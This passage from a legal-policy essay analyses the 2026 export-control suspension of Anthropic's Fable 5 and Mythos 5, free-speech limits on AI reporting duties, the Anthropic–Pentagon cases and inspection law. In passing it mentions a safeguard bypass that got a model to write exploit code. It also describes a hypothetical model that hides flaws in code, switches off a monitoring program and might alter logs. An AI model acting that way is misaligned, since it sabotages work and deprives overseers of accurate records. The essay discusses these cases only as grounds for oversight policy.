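On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could have access to either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Gold (2026), in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, reported for CNN that many of the company's staff would be unable to use the models. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened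 Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. Its older models stayed available. The order did not require a worldwide shutdown and left American staff free to use both models.

Accounts of the reason differ. The letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, which was based on a copy. The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code exploiting one. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw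 the model. Anthropic responded in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the exploit. The company had an obvious interest in that result, though other laboratories could check such a claim.

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June a second letter exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter, which expressly covered deemed exports. According to a note by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, the letter gave no relief for Fable 5. On 30 June a third letter ended the requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos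 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access the next day.

| Period | What Anthropic's foreign staff could use without a licence |
|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Both models |
| 12 to 26 June | Neither |
| 26 to 30 June | Mythos 5, but not Fable 5 |
| From 30 June | Both models |

Under the letters' terms, then, a foreign employee could for four days use the version with fewer safeguards but not the one with more. That is hard to explain as a judgement about which staff were dangerous, and easier to explain if the officials were thinking about customers and the order covered employees because the definition of a foreign person includes them. As some evidence against this reading, one of Gold's sources said that officials had discussed a ban on foreign nationals working on such models while preparing the June executive order on AI, although the idea never reached a draft.

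### The legal basis and the objections to it

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions. Section 744.22 of the regulations lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. § 4817) lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

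The clearest mismatch is geographic, because Section 744.22 names a set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, while the order reached Canadians. A former legal adviser to the State Department wrote in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* that is-informed letters are common in the chip trade but one this broad was unprecedented. The government could reply that a rival's intelligence service might work through a Canadian account. That reply is reasonable for anonymous customers but much weaker for employees, whom the company has interviewed and hired and can monitor.

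The next difficulty is procedural. In a letter from Representative Liccardo's office (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice procedure that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). He was comparing the letters with licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review, so his answer does not address the separate procedure in the 2018 act.

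The largest question is whether using a model is an export. A customer who sends a prompt to Fable 5 gets an answer and never sees the weights or the code. The Mayer Brown note cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. Critics of the order read the bill as a sign that the bureau lacks that power now. That inference is fair but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass bills to remove a doubt about existing law.

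Commerce could argue that access amounts to a slow release of the technology, because a rival can train its own model on the replies of a better one, a practice called distillation. The essay in Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the deemed-export rule leaves out object code even though people can reconstruct source code from it with enough effort. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, offers another answer and thinks the legal framework at least plausible. If a model's reply explains how to build a cyberweapon that the regulations control, the reply may itself be technology. But the order covered every use of the model, not only replies of that kind.

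The same essay suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the exclusion for published software, since Fable 5 was on general sale. That argument seems unlikely to succeed, because the public could use the model but could not copy it or pass it on.

These objections are strongest for customers and weaker inside the company. Rozenshtein calls the weights the cleanest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. A control on them would barely affect ordinary users but would cover employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. The Harvard essay also says that access to weights is probably a release. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who only asked Mythos 5 to write code was in much the same legal position as a customer, unlike a foreign researcher who retrained the model or examined its internals. The researcher's lawyer might still argue that weights resemble object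 code, since a computer runs them and nobody can read them, but no court has considered the point.

Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, makes the case for the order as an export lawyer would. If officials believe that foreigners could unlock a dangerous capability, the cautious course is to stop the release first and argue about the technical merits later. A release cannot be undone, so a short mistaken ban may do less harm than a short mistaken permission. The argument holds only if the ban is short, though, and the letter set no date for reviewing the ban.

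### The Legion suit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the United States in federal court in Washington on 23 June (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). Anthropic was not a party to the suit. Legion had built its product on Fable 5, and its software team includes Canadians working from Canada. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the judge to set the order aside.

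Legion argued that the order went beyond both the 2018 act and the emergency powers law that supports US sanctions, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The emergency law exempts "informational materials", which Legion claimed included the model and its replies. Since the letter did not cite the emergency law, the argument would probably have mattered only if the government had changed its defence.

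No judge ruled on any of this. Legion dropped its claims after the government withdrew the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July). The suit was a poor test of internal use anyway, because Legion's developers were customers outside the United States. A court could have ruled for them on remote access without addressing foreign researchers at Anthropic's own offices. The court also never heard the free-speech argument that software authors raised in the encryption cases of the 1990s.

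### Whether Anthropic lost any research

Rozenshtein warned in the first days of the order that a control on the weights might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the fault. The public record neither confirms nor refutes this. No published account describes an experiment at Anthropic that stopped or a researcher who left because of the order. The closest evidence is a New York Times report, relayed in NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, which described managers giving changing explanations and staff asking one another what the problem was.

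Anthropic trained a new safety filter during the 18 days and said that it blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, so the ban did not prevent the repair. The ban may have slowed the work, and Anthropic had good reason not to complain in public while it was negotiating with the government. The exemption for foreign staff on 26 June, four days before the general release, suggests that somebody thought their absence mattered.

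The interruptions are easier to see outside the company. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models it was testing, so the order, made on security grounds, halted a government safety evaluation. Legion's Canadian developers lost the tool they worked with.

### How far the precedent carries

The episode settled no legal question, because the department withdrew the order before a court could test it, but it has been more effective as a warning. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the June executive order, whose early-access scheme is formally voluntary. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, and called this a short-term step. The timing suggests that the letter to Anthropic had some influence, although OpenAI might have agreed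 without it.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, worries that private letters can accumulate into a rule that nobody debated. He separates two theories an official might hold. Under the first, the government controls a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do with other models. Under the second, the government can control any model with a sensitive capability, even if rival models share it. Anthropic's defence assumed the first theory, but the order looks more like the second, which would cover nearly every frontier model. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that the bureau could instead publish technical thresholds in a holding category that the regulations already provide. In August, five senators similarly asked for public standards in a letter from Senator Schiff's office (2026), and also asked how officials would avoid cutting off foreign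 employees who pose no risk.

The deemed-export rule applies whether or not a model is on sale. The bureau could send the same letter about K, which has no customers. The best objection to the June order would then largely disappear, because the foreign staff who build K handle its weights and code directly. The objections about countries and procedure would remain, along with the general limits on agency power. The government's claim is therefore strongest for internal use, where the controls would also harm research most.

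A hypothetical example shows how much such an order differs from a reporting duty. Suppose a developer employs 1,000 researchers, 300 of whom count as foreign nationals under the rule, and a letter bars those 300 from using its best model for two weeks. If they can still use older models but produce a quarter less, the company loses 150 person-weeks of work, almost twice the 80 that four quarterly summaries took in the earlier example. If their output falls by only a tenth, the company still loses 60 person-weeks in two weeks, three-quarters of what a year of reporting took. The loss also falls entirely on researchers whom nobody has accused of anything.

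The June order is good evidence against licensing internal access by nationality, especially without notice, but weak evidence against summaries, which don't stop anyone from working. However, if an official who learned of K from a summary could tell the Commerce Department, and the department could then bar a third of the team by letter, a developer would have a strong reason to write the summary as vaguely as possible. This danger is mainly in New York, which may share summaries more widely than California. A rule against using summaries as grounds for export orders would remove most of developers' fear.

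## Free speech objections to reporting duties and limits on research

Nobody argued in court that the June 2026 export order restricted speech, but developers still have two free speech arguments against oversight of internal use. The first is that a duty to report forces a company to speak. This argument could be used against the state laws on summaries and published frameworks. The second is that a limit on building, running or sharing a model stops a company from speaking. This could be used against export letters and any cap on what internal models may do.

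The First Amendment protects companies as well as people, but it allows the government to require many kinds of filings, such as tax returns and accident reports. Whether a court upholds a reporting duty usually depends on how strictly it reviews the duty.

### The levels of review

| Level | What the government must show | Speech it typically covers |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | The duty is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome | Plain facts about what a company offers |
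| *Central Hudson* | The interest is substantial, the rule directly advances it, and the rule goes no further than it needs to | Advertising and other commercial speech |
| Strict scrutiny | The interest is compelling and no less restrictive rule would serve it | Opinions, and statements on public controversies |

The most relaxed standard comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require that disclosure because an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services. *Central Hudson* (1980) applied a stricter test to New York's ban on electric utilities promoting the use of electricity. The Court accepted that saving energy was a substantial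 interest but struck down the ban because it was broader than necessary. Under strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard, the government usually loses.

A disclosure duty can lose the relaxed standard of *Zauderer* when the required statement is more than a plain fact. *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) concerned a California law that made crisis pregnancy centres, which discourage abortion, tell clients about state-funded abortions. The Court refused to apply the relaxed standard because the notice, though accurate, described the state's services instead of the centres' own and dealt with a controversial subject. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit blocked a compulsory cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. Even a factual notice can fail if it is too burdensome. In 2019 the same court stopped San Francisco from making soda advertisers give a fifth of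 each advertisement to a health warning.

*Zauderer* grew out of advertising, and the hypothetical model K is not for sale, so a developer could argue that a report on K involves no commercial transaction and falls outside the relaxed standard. xAI has made a version of this argument about training data. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) explains that the company wants to limit *Zauderer* to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising or, failing that, to speech that proposes a sale. He warns that either limit would call SB 53 and the RAISE Act into question, along with many financial, environmental and health disclosures. The Supreme Court recently declined to reconsider the doctrine in a case about graphic cigarette warnings.

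### Two California reporting duties that failed

In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled against two California laws that required companies to write reports for the state.

The California law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* required large social media companies to send the attorney general reports twice a year, for publication, on whether their terms of service defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they dealt with posts in those categories. The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand, but the appeal judges applied strict scrutiny, because a company that explains what it counts as hate speech is giving its opinion on a political question. They suggested the state could have asked whether a company moderated certain categories without making it define them. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the provisions on those categories.

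The other case, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, is closer to rules requiring reports on internal use. The law in that case required online businesses to assess whether a service that children were likely to use could harm them, including by showing them harmful content, and to plan how to reduce the risk before offering it. The state pointed out that the assessments would remain confidential, but the court said the First Amendment still applied because businesses had to write down opinions they might prefer not to form. It cited *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state their main donors' names in confidence.

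Confidential reporting, which answers most of the trade-secret objection, therefore does not settle the speech objection. It still helps, because a confidential report does not force a company to say anything to its customers, and other courts have given that more weight. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit rejected an investment manager's claim that the First Amendment let it refuse to report its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The court treated a report made only to the agency as ordinary regulation.

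NetChoice's victory was also narrower than it looks, because the judges said that a duty to measure certain other risks and report them to the government might not create a problem. They objected that this law made companies judge which speech was bad for children, and so made them censors for the state. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and damage, and a company can summarize the chance that K will sabotage the company's code without rating anyone's speech.

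### The speech claim in X.AI v. Bonta

California's law on training-data summaries has done better so far. xAI made two main arguments for stricter review. The first was that the law regulates speech by its content, because it exempts systems for security, aircraft operation and national defence. The second was that legislators acted partly out of concern about biased AI, which would make the disclosures controversial. Sokhansanj thought the first argument weak, since the exemptions depend on a system's purpose and favour no viewpoint. On the second, he noted that the law requires no statement about bias, only facts about where data came from and what it contains.

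Judge Bernal rejected xAI's speech claim as well as its takings claim when he refused to suspend the law in March 2026. At that stage he had to decide only whether xAI was likely to win, and the appeal is still pending. The Knight Institute has urged the appeal judges to apply relaxed review to laws that provide accurate information about commercial products, and argued that xAI had not shown an undue burden on its speech. That reasoning would protect a duty to describe the data behind a chatbot on sale. It would have to be extended to protect a duty to report on a model that no customer can use, because such a report informs officials about a danger rather than buyers about a product.

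### Facts and opinions in a report on K

Most of the invented report on K, including K's permissions, test results and monitoring incident, would count as fact under any of these cases. If a statute required only these items, a developer would have trouble arguing that they were opinions. It could dispute a number, but the statute would not be forcing it to express a view it rejects.

A summary of an "assessment of catastrophic risk" goes further, because an assessment ends in a judgement, such as that sabotage by K is very unlikely to cause a disaster. Experts disagree about these dangers much as they do about glyphosate. But the weedkiller's makers had to print a warning they thought false, while a developer in California may write that the risk is negligible and give its reasons. The developer is also summarising an assessment it has already made, by a method it chose. SB 53 penalises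 materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but not those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A law that made every developer declare its internal models a threat to humanity would probably not survive a free speech challenge.

The published framework is more open to a free speech challenge than the summary, because the company must explain its views on the same disputed subject to the public. The company again writes its own thresholds and reasons, but its lawyers could cite *X Corp.* to argue that the state is drawing it into a public debate. An audit avoids part of the problem because the auditor gives the opinion, although the company may then have to help publish criticism of itself.

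If a court did apply strict scrutiny, California could easily show a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths. It would have more trouble showing that no less restrictive law would work, because a developer could propose a duty to report only test scores, permissions and incidents. A legislature can prepare for that argument by requiring those facts and making any overall judgement about risk optional. Officials would lose some useful reasoning from developers, but they could form their own opinion from the facts.

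### What the encryption cases decided

Opponents of limits on models often cite the encryption cases of the 1990s to argue that computer code is speech. Three men brought those cases to challenge US rules that treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to send it abroad or post it online.

| Plaintiff | What he wanted to share | What the courts said | How the case ended |
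|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley | His encryption program, Snuffle, and a paper about it | A trial judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled in 1999, by two votes to one, that the licensing rule was unconstitutional | The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, then never reheard it because the government loosened the rules |
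| Philip Karn, an engineer | A disk of source code that a book had already printed | A trial judge ruled in 1996 that the control was lawful even if the code was speech | An appeal court sent the case back in 1997, after control had moved to the Commerce Department, without deciding the speech question |
| Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio | Encryption programs on a website for his course | A trial judge sided with the government in 1998. The Sixth Circuit ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code | The Sixth Circuit sent the case back because the rules had changed, and never decided whether they were lawful |

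Bernstein is the most famous of the three, but the appeal ruling in his favour has no force as precedent. The case ended on a technicality a few years later, after the restrictions had gone (Straight Arrow News, 2026). Only the appellate ruling in *Junger* still stands, and it binds federal courts in just four states, none of them California. The lawsuits may have helped change the policy, but no final judgment struck it down.

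The reasoning in the withdrawn opinion is still useful to anyone designing a licence. The panel objected that officials could refuse permission to publish without clear standards, a firm deadline or prompt review by a judge. Courts have long distrusted such rules, which they call prior restraints. Since *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, they have expected a censor to decide quickly and to go to court itself if it wants a ban to last. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic had none of these protections.

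In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit also said that the government could restrict code because of what it does, as long as the rule served an important interest and restricted no more speech than necessary. The Second Circuit followed the same approach in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). It accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it.

### Whether weights are speech

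Source code won protection in *Junger* because programmers read it to exchange ideas. Nobody reads a large model's weights that way. A training program sets them, and people mostly want them to run the model. Straight Arrow News reports that Rozenshtein, the law professor who found the June order's legal framework plausible, sees no reason why distributing weights should automatically be protected, and that he distinguishes weights from academic papers and human-readable source code.

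There are two arguments for protecting model weights as speech. First, a developer decides what its model will refuse, what tone it takes and how it answers moral questions, so the weights record editorial choices, even though no one could find those choices by reading the weights. Second, researchers publish weights so that others can study them, much as they publish data. Free speech groups have taken up the first argument. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute supported Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon by joining the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). One coalition brief, quoted by Straight Arrow News, called it "classic compelled speech" to make Claude express ideas that Anthropic rejects.

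That argument is better suited to a model's answers than to its weights. A rule that made Claude praise the government would raise an obvious speech problem, but a rule against copying Claude's weights to an unguarded server would not. Courts may never need to settle the question for all weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible advice for a legislature, since a deadline for licensing decisions and judicial review are small burdens compared with having a court strike down the whole scheme.

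### Running an unpublished model

Running K inside the company differs from publishing its weights, because K communicates with no audience when it edits training code or starts an experiment. Courts generally protect conduct as speech only when someone intends it to carry a message and an observer would probably understand it. Under that test, a rule that K may not start training runs without a person's approval restricts conduct. A court would probably uphold it under the intermediate standard of *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), which let the government punish a protester for burning his draft card because the ban served a purpose unrelated to his message.

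Developers can reply that a model creates information when it analyses data for them, and that the Supreme Court said in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that creating information is speech, as well as spreading it. An employee who asks K a question is also receiving information, which the First Amendment protects to some extent. These replies are stronger against a rule that singles out particular subjects. A state that forbade staff to ask K about nerve agents would be restricting an inquiry because of its content, whereas one that required K to run without internet access during such work would be regulating a hazard.

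The same distinction partly answers whether research is speech. Publishing results clearly is, and so is discussing them with a foreign colleague. The experiment itself has much weaker protection. Controls on dangerous pathogens have applied to laboratories for decades on the basis that handling plague bacteria is conduct, not speech. An AI developer can object that its experiments consist entirely of code and text, but a program that retrains a model on thousands of chips carries out a task as well as describing it, as the *Corley* judges said of the DVD software.

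### Anthropic's case against the Pentagon

Another speech objection is that officials will use oversight powers to punish companies that criticise them. This fear has a recent basis. Anthropic's contracts with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to drop the limits, and its chief executive publicly explained why.

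The dispute escalated within days. Dario Amodei published a statement on 26 February 2026, and the next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. He then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems.

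Anthropic sued in San Francisco and won most of its case on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin gave her reasons in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A company that alleges retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government must then prove that it would have done the same without the speech.

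Lin found that the first three points were beyond serious dispute. In the four-page memo behind the designation, an official complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government said it would have reached the same view of the risk even if the company had refused the contract terms quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the same restrictions had been in place for two years while the department praised Claude and cleared Anthropic for secret work. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, the same official told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

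She also ruled for Anthropic on other grounds:

- The government gave the company no notice or chance to respond before it acted, which violated due process. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only through the lawsuit.
- The statute Hegseth used covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and Anthropic did not fit that definition.
- The designation was arbitrary. Its main technical claim was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the evidence showed that the company cannot reach a model once the military has installed it.

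Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and Lin did not decide whether the government had discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint. The argument that officials may not dictate what a model says therefore remains unresolved.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit reached nearly the opposite result. Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under a second statute, which the company had to challenge in that court. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that this law covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The judges held, by two votes to one, that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. They found no causal link between Anthropic's speech and its exclusion, because the department had tolerated the company's advocacy for years and had kept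 negotiating after Amodei published articles calling for limits on AI.

The two courts read the evidence of continued negotiations differently. The D.C. Circuit took it as a sign that officials did not mind the criticism, while Lin took it as a sign that they did not really fear sabotage and would have made a quiet deal after a public punishment. Her reading fits the timing and the officials' own words better. But the measures before her were also much broader, covering every federal agency and contractors' private business, so the two outcomes conflict less than they seem to. The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in the California case, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

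Neither dispute is completely over. The government appealed against Lin's March preliminary injunction, and both sides asked the Ninth Circuit to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Her August judgment remains in place, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, while the Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Samuel Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it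 had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Whether reports could become a means of punishment

The Pentagon used its power as a customer and needed no report on Anthropic's internal use, but a hostile official would still find such reports useful. The memo against Anthropic relied on a mistaken technical claim, which the company could disprove. An official with the results of K's sabotage test could truthfully write that the developer, in its own tests, had caught its model hiding flaws in code. The developer would then find it much harder to prove that its public criticism was the real reason for a ban. Rivals with the same failure rate might face no action.

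Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the second statute, the official would not have to show bad intent either. National Law Review warns that the ruling could reach ordinary commercial features, such as a supplier's ability to cut off a customer who does not pay. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in dissent that the government could now exclude any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions it disliked.

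The scale of the resulting fear is uncertain. Lin cited a brief by 38 employees of AI companies, who said the measures would chill professional debate, and another by trade associations whose members worried that they might be next. These are predictions from Anthropic's supporters. Amodei kept speaking publicly, and in September he called for the industry to slow down. Smaller companies that depend on one government contract may well be more cautious.

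The risk depends mostly on how much discretion an official has. Under SB 53, a developer pays a fine only if the attorney general sues and persuades a judge that the company broke a stated duty. An export letter or a supply-chain designation takes effect before a court reviews it, and the company has to sue to challenge it. New York's summaries need particular care because they go to the Department of Financial Services. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA accused the department's former head of pressing insurers to drop it because of its views, and a unanimous Supreme Court held that the allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. The state could reduce the risk by forbidding anyone who receives a summary to use it in decisions about contracts or licences without first letting the developer respond.

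## Inspections, subpoenas and the reach of one state's law

Officials who wanted to punish a company for its public statements could also send inspectors to search its offices. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by state and federal officials, and it protects businesses as well as homes. Proposals to let officials enter a laboratory or read an internal model's logs raise more problems under the amendment than summaries a developer writes itself, which raise few.

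### Warrants and subpoenas

In the 1960s Seattle's fire chief could enter any building except the inside of a home as often as he thought necessary. The owner of a locked warehouse was convicted for refusing to admit an inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), holding that officials need consent or a warrant to enter the parts of a business that are not open to the public. That rule would cover an AI laboratory.

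This kind of warrant is easier to get than a police search warrant because officials do not have to suspect a violation. The judge considers how much the public needs the rule enforced. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court also required warrants for federal workplace-safety inspections, but said that a neutral plan for choosing which businesses to visit could justify one. A plan to inspect every large frontier developer twice a year would probably be enough.

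An agency can get a company's records more easily than it can enter its premises. It can demand them by administrative subpoena, a written order that the agency issues itself. The demand must be limited in scope, relevant to the agency's purpose and specific enough that complying is not unreasonably burdensome. A subpoena for every document that mentions the hypothetical model K would probably fail, but one for the logs from the six hours when K had switched off a monitoring program would probably succeed, even if the state had no reason to think that anyone had broken the law.

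| Route | What officials need | When the company can object |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The company's permission | At any time, by refusing |
| Administrative subpoena | A limited, relevant and specific demand for records | Before it faces a penalty |
| Administrative warrant | A judge's approval, without suspicion of a violation | Often only afterwards, because a judge can issue the warrant without hearing the company |
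| Inspection without a warrant | A closely regulated industry and a carefully drafted statute | Afterwards |

SB 53 has no subpoena procedure of its own. But California law gives the heads of state departments a general power to subpoena records on matters within their jurisdiction, and the attorney general could probably use that power to obtain the assessment behind a developer's summary.

### Whether AI development is a closely regulated industry

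The exception in the last row covers industries that the government has supervised so heavily that owners should expect inspections. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police had searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen cars. The Supreme Court upheld the search and explained when a law may allow others like it:

- the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry;
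- inspections without a warrant must be necessary to the regulation;
- the law must make inspections regular and limited enough to substitute for a warrant.

The Court narrowed the exception in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. An operator who refused risked six months in jail. By five votes to four, the justices struck down the duty to show the records, because operators had no chance to take an objection to a neutral decision-maker before complying. The majority worried that officers could use inspections as a pretext to harass a business.

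Los Angeles had argued that hotels were closely regulated. The majority replied that the Court had recognised only four such industries in 45 years: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. It did not consider hotels intrinsically dangerous, and it gave little weight to ordinary rules, such as those requiring business licences and clean bed linen. Little, in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, read the decision as narrowing the exception for closely regulated industries. The exception survived, and in 2021 the Ninth Circuit relied on it in *Killgore v. City of South El Monte* to uphold warrantless searches of a massage business.

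Frontier AI is more plausibly dangerous than hotels, since the Hugging Face attack harmed an outside company. But mining had a long record of deaths, while the worst dangers of AI are still predictions. AI also has little history of regulation. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026 and provides for no inspections, so it gives developers no notice that officials may inspect them.

AI's short history of regulation would not settle whether it counts as closely regulated. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the mining case, the Court remarked that if the length of regulation were the only test, a dangerous new industry such as nuclear power could never qualify. But a legislature probably could not make AI closely regulated just by passing an inspection rule. In *Patel*, Los Angeles did not argue that its guest-record law had that effect on hotels, and the majority called this wise.

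Necessity would be the hardest condition to meet. According to a dissent in the Seattle case, the city carried out more than 85,000 fire inspections of commercial and industrial buildings in 1965, so warrants might have been a real burden there. If a state inspected ten AI developers every month, it would need at most 120 warrants a year. It could still make surprise inspections, because officials can obtain a warrant without telling the company. Surprise would matter if staff, or a model with access to the logs, might alter the logs after a warning. A court would probably not treat AI development as closely regulated today, and a state would lose little by assuming that it needs warrants.

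### How nuclear plants came to have resident inspectors

Kwon and Casper give nuclear plants as their example of government inspectors working on site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules require plants to give resident inspectors free office space and the same access as regular employees. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Anthropic voluntarily promised similar access to its embedded evaluators, but a power company cannot withdraw inspectors' access or negotiate over what they report.

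Several legal features support this arrangement:

- Nobody may run a commercial reactor without a federal licence, and the operator accepts inspection as a condition of holding one. The Seattle ruling expressly left licensing programmes with prior inspections to case-by-case review.
- Congress authorised the inspections in the Atomic Energy Act.
- The licence and the safety rules tell inspectors what to check, which limits their discretion.
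- The government has controlled nuclear material since the industry began, so no operator had much reason to expect privacy from it.

AI developers hold no comparable licence. The disclosure statements that New York and Illinois require would be a poor substitute, since Los Angeles requires every business to have a licence and this did not make hotels closely regulated. A real licensing system is therefore the surest legal basis for resident inspectors, but it is also the kind of oversight most likely to delay research. A legislature that used licensing to answer the legal objection would have to accept that risk of delay.

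Congress could instead mandate private audits. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), a draft bill that two House members proposed in June 2026 would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. The Fourth Amendment might apply even though the auditors are private. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules, but upheld the tests. A fixed schedule and a written safety plan to check against would help an audit law survive the same review.

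### Research done in another state

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. Courts have inferred from this that a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause. Some companies argue that it also stops a state from controlling what they do elsewhere.

The Supreme Court rejected the broadest form of that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in stalls too small to turn around in, or from their offspring. California imports almost all its pork, so farmers in other states would bear most of the cost. Two farm groups argued that state laws controlling commerce outside the state were almost automatically invalid. The Court found no such rule in its earlier cases and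 noted that nearly every state law has effects beyond the state's borders. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) describes the decision as a general narrowing of the doctrine.

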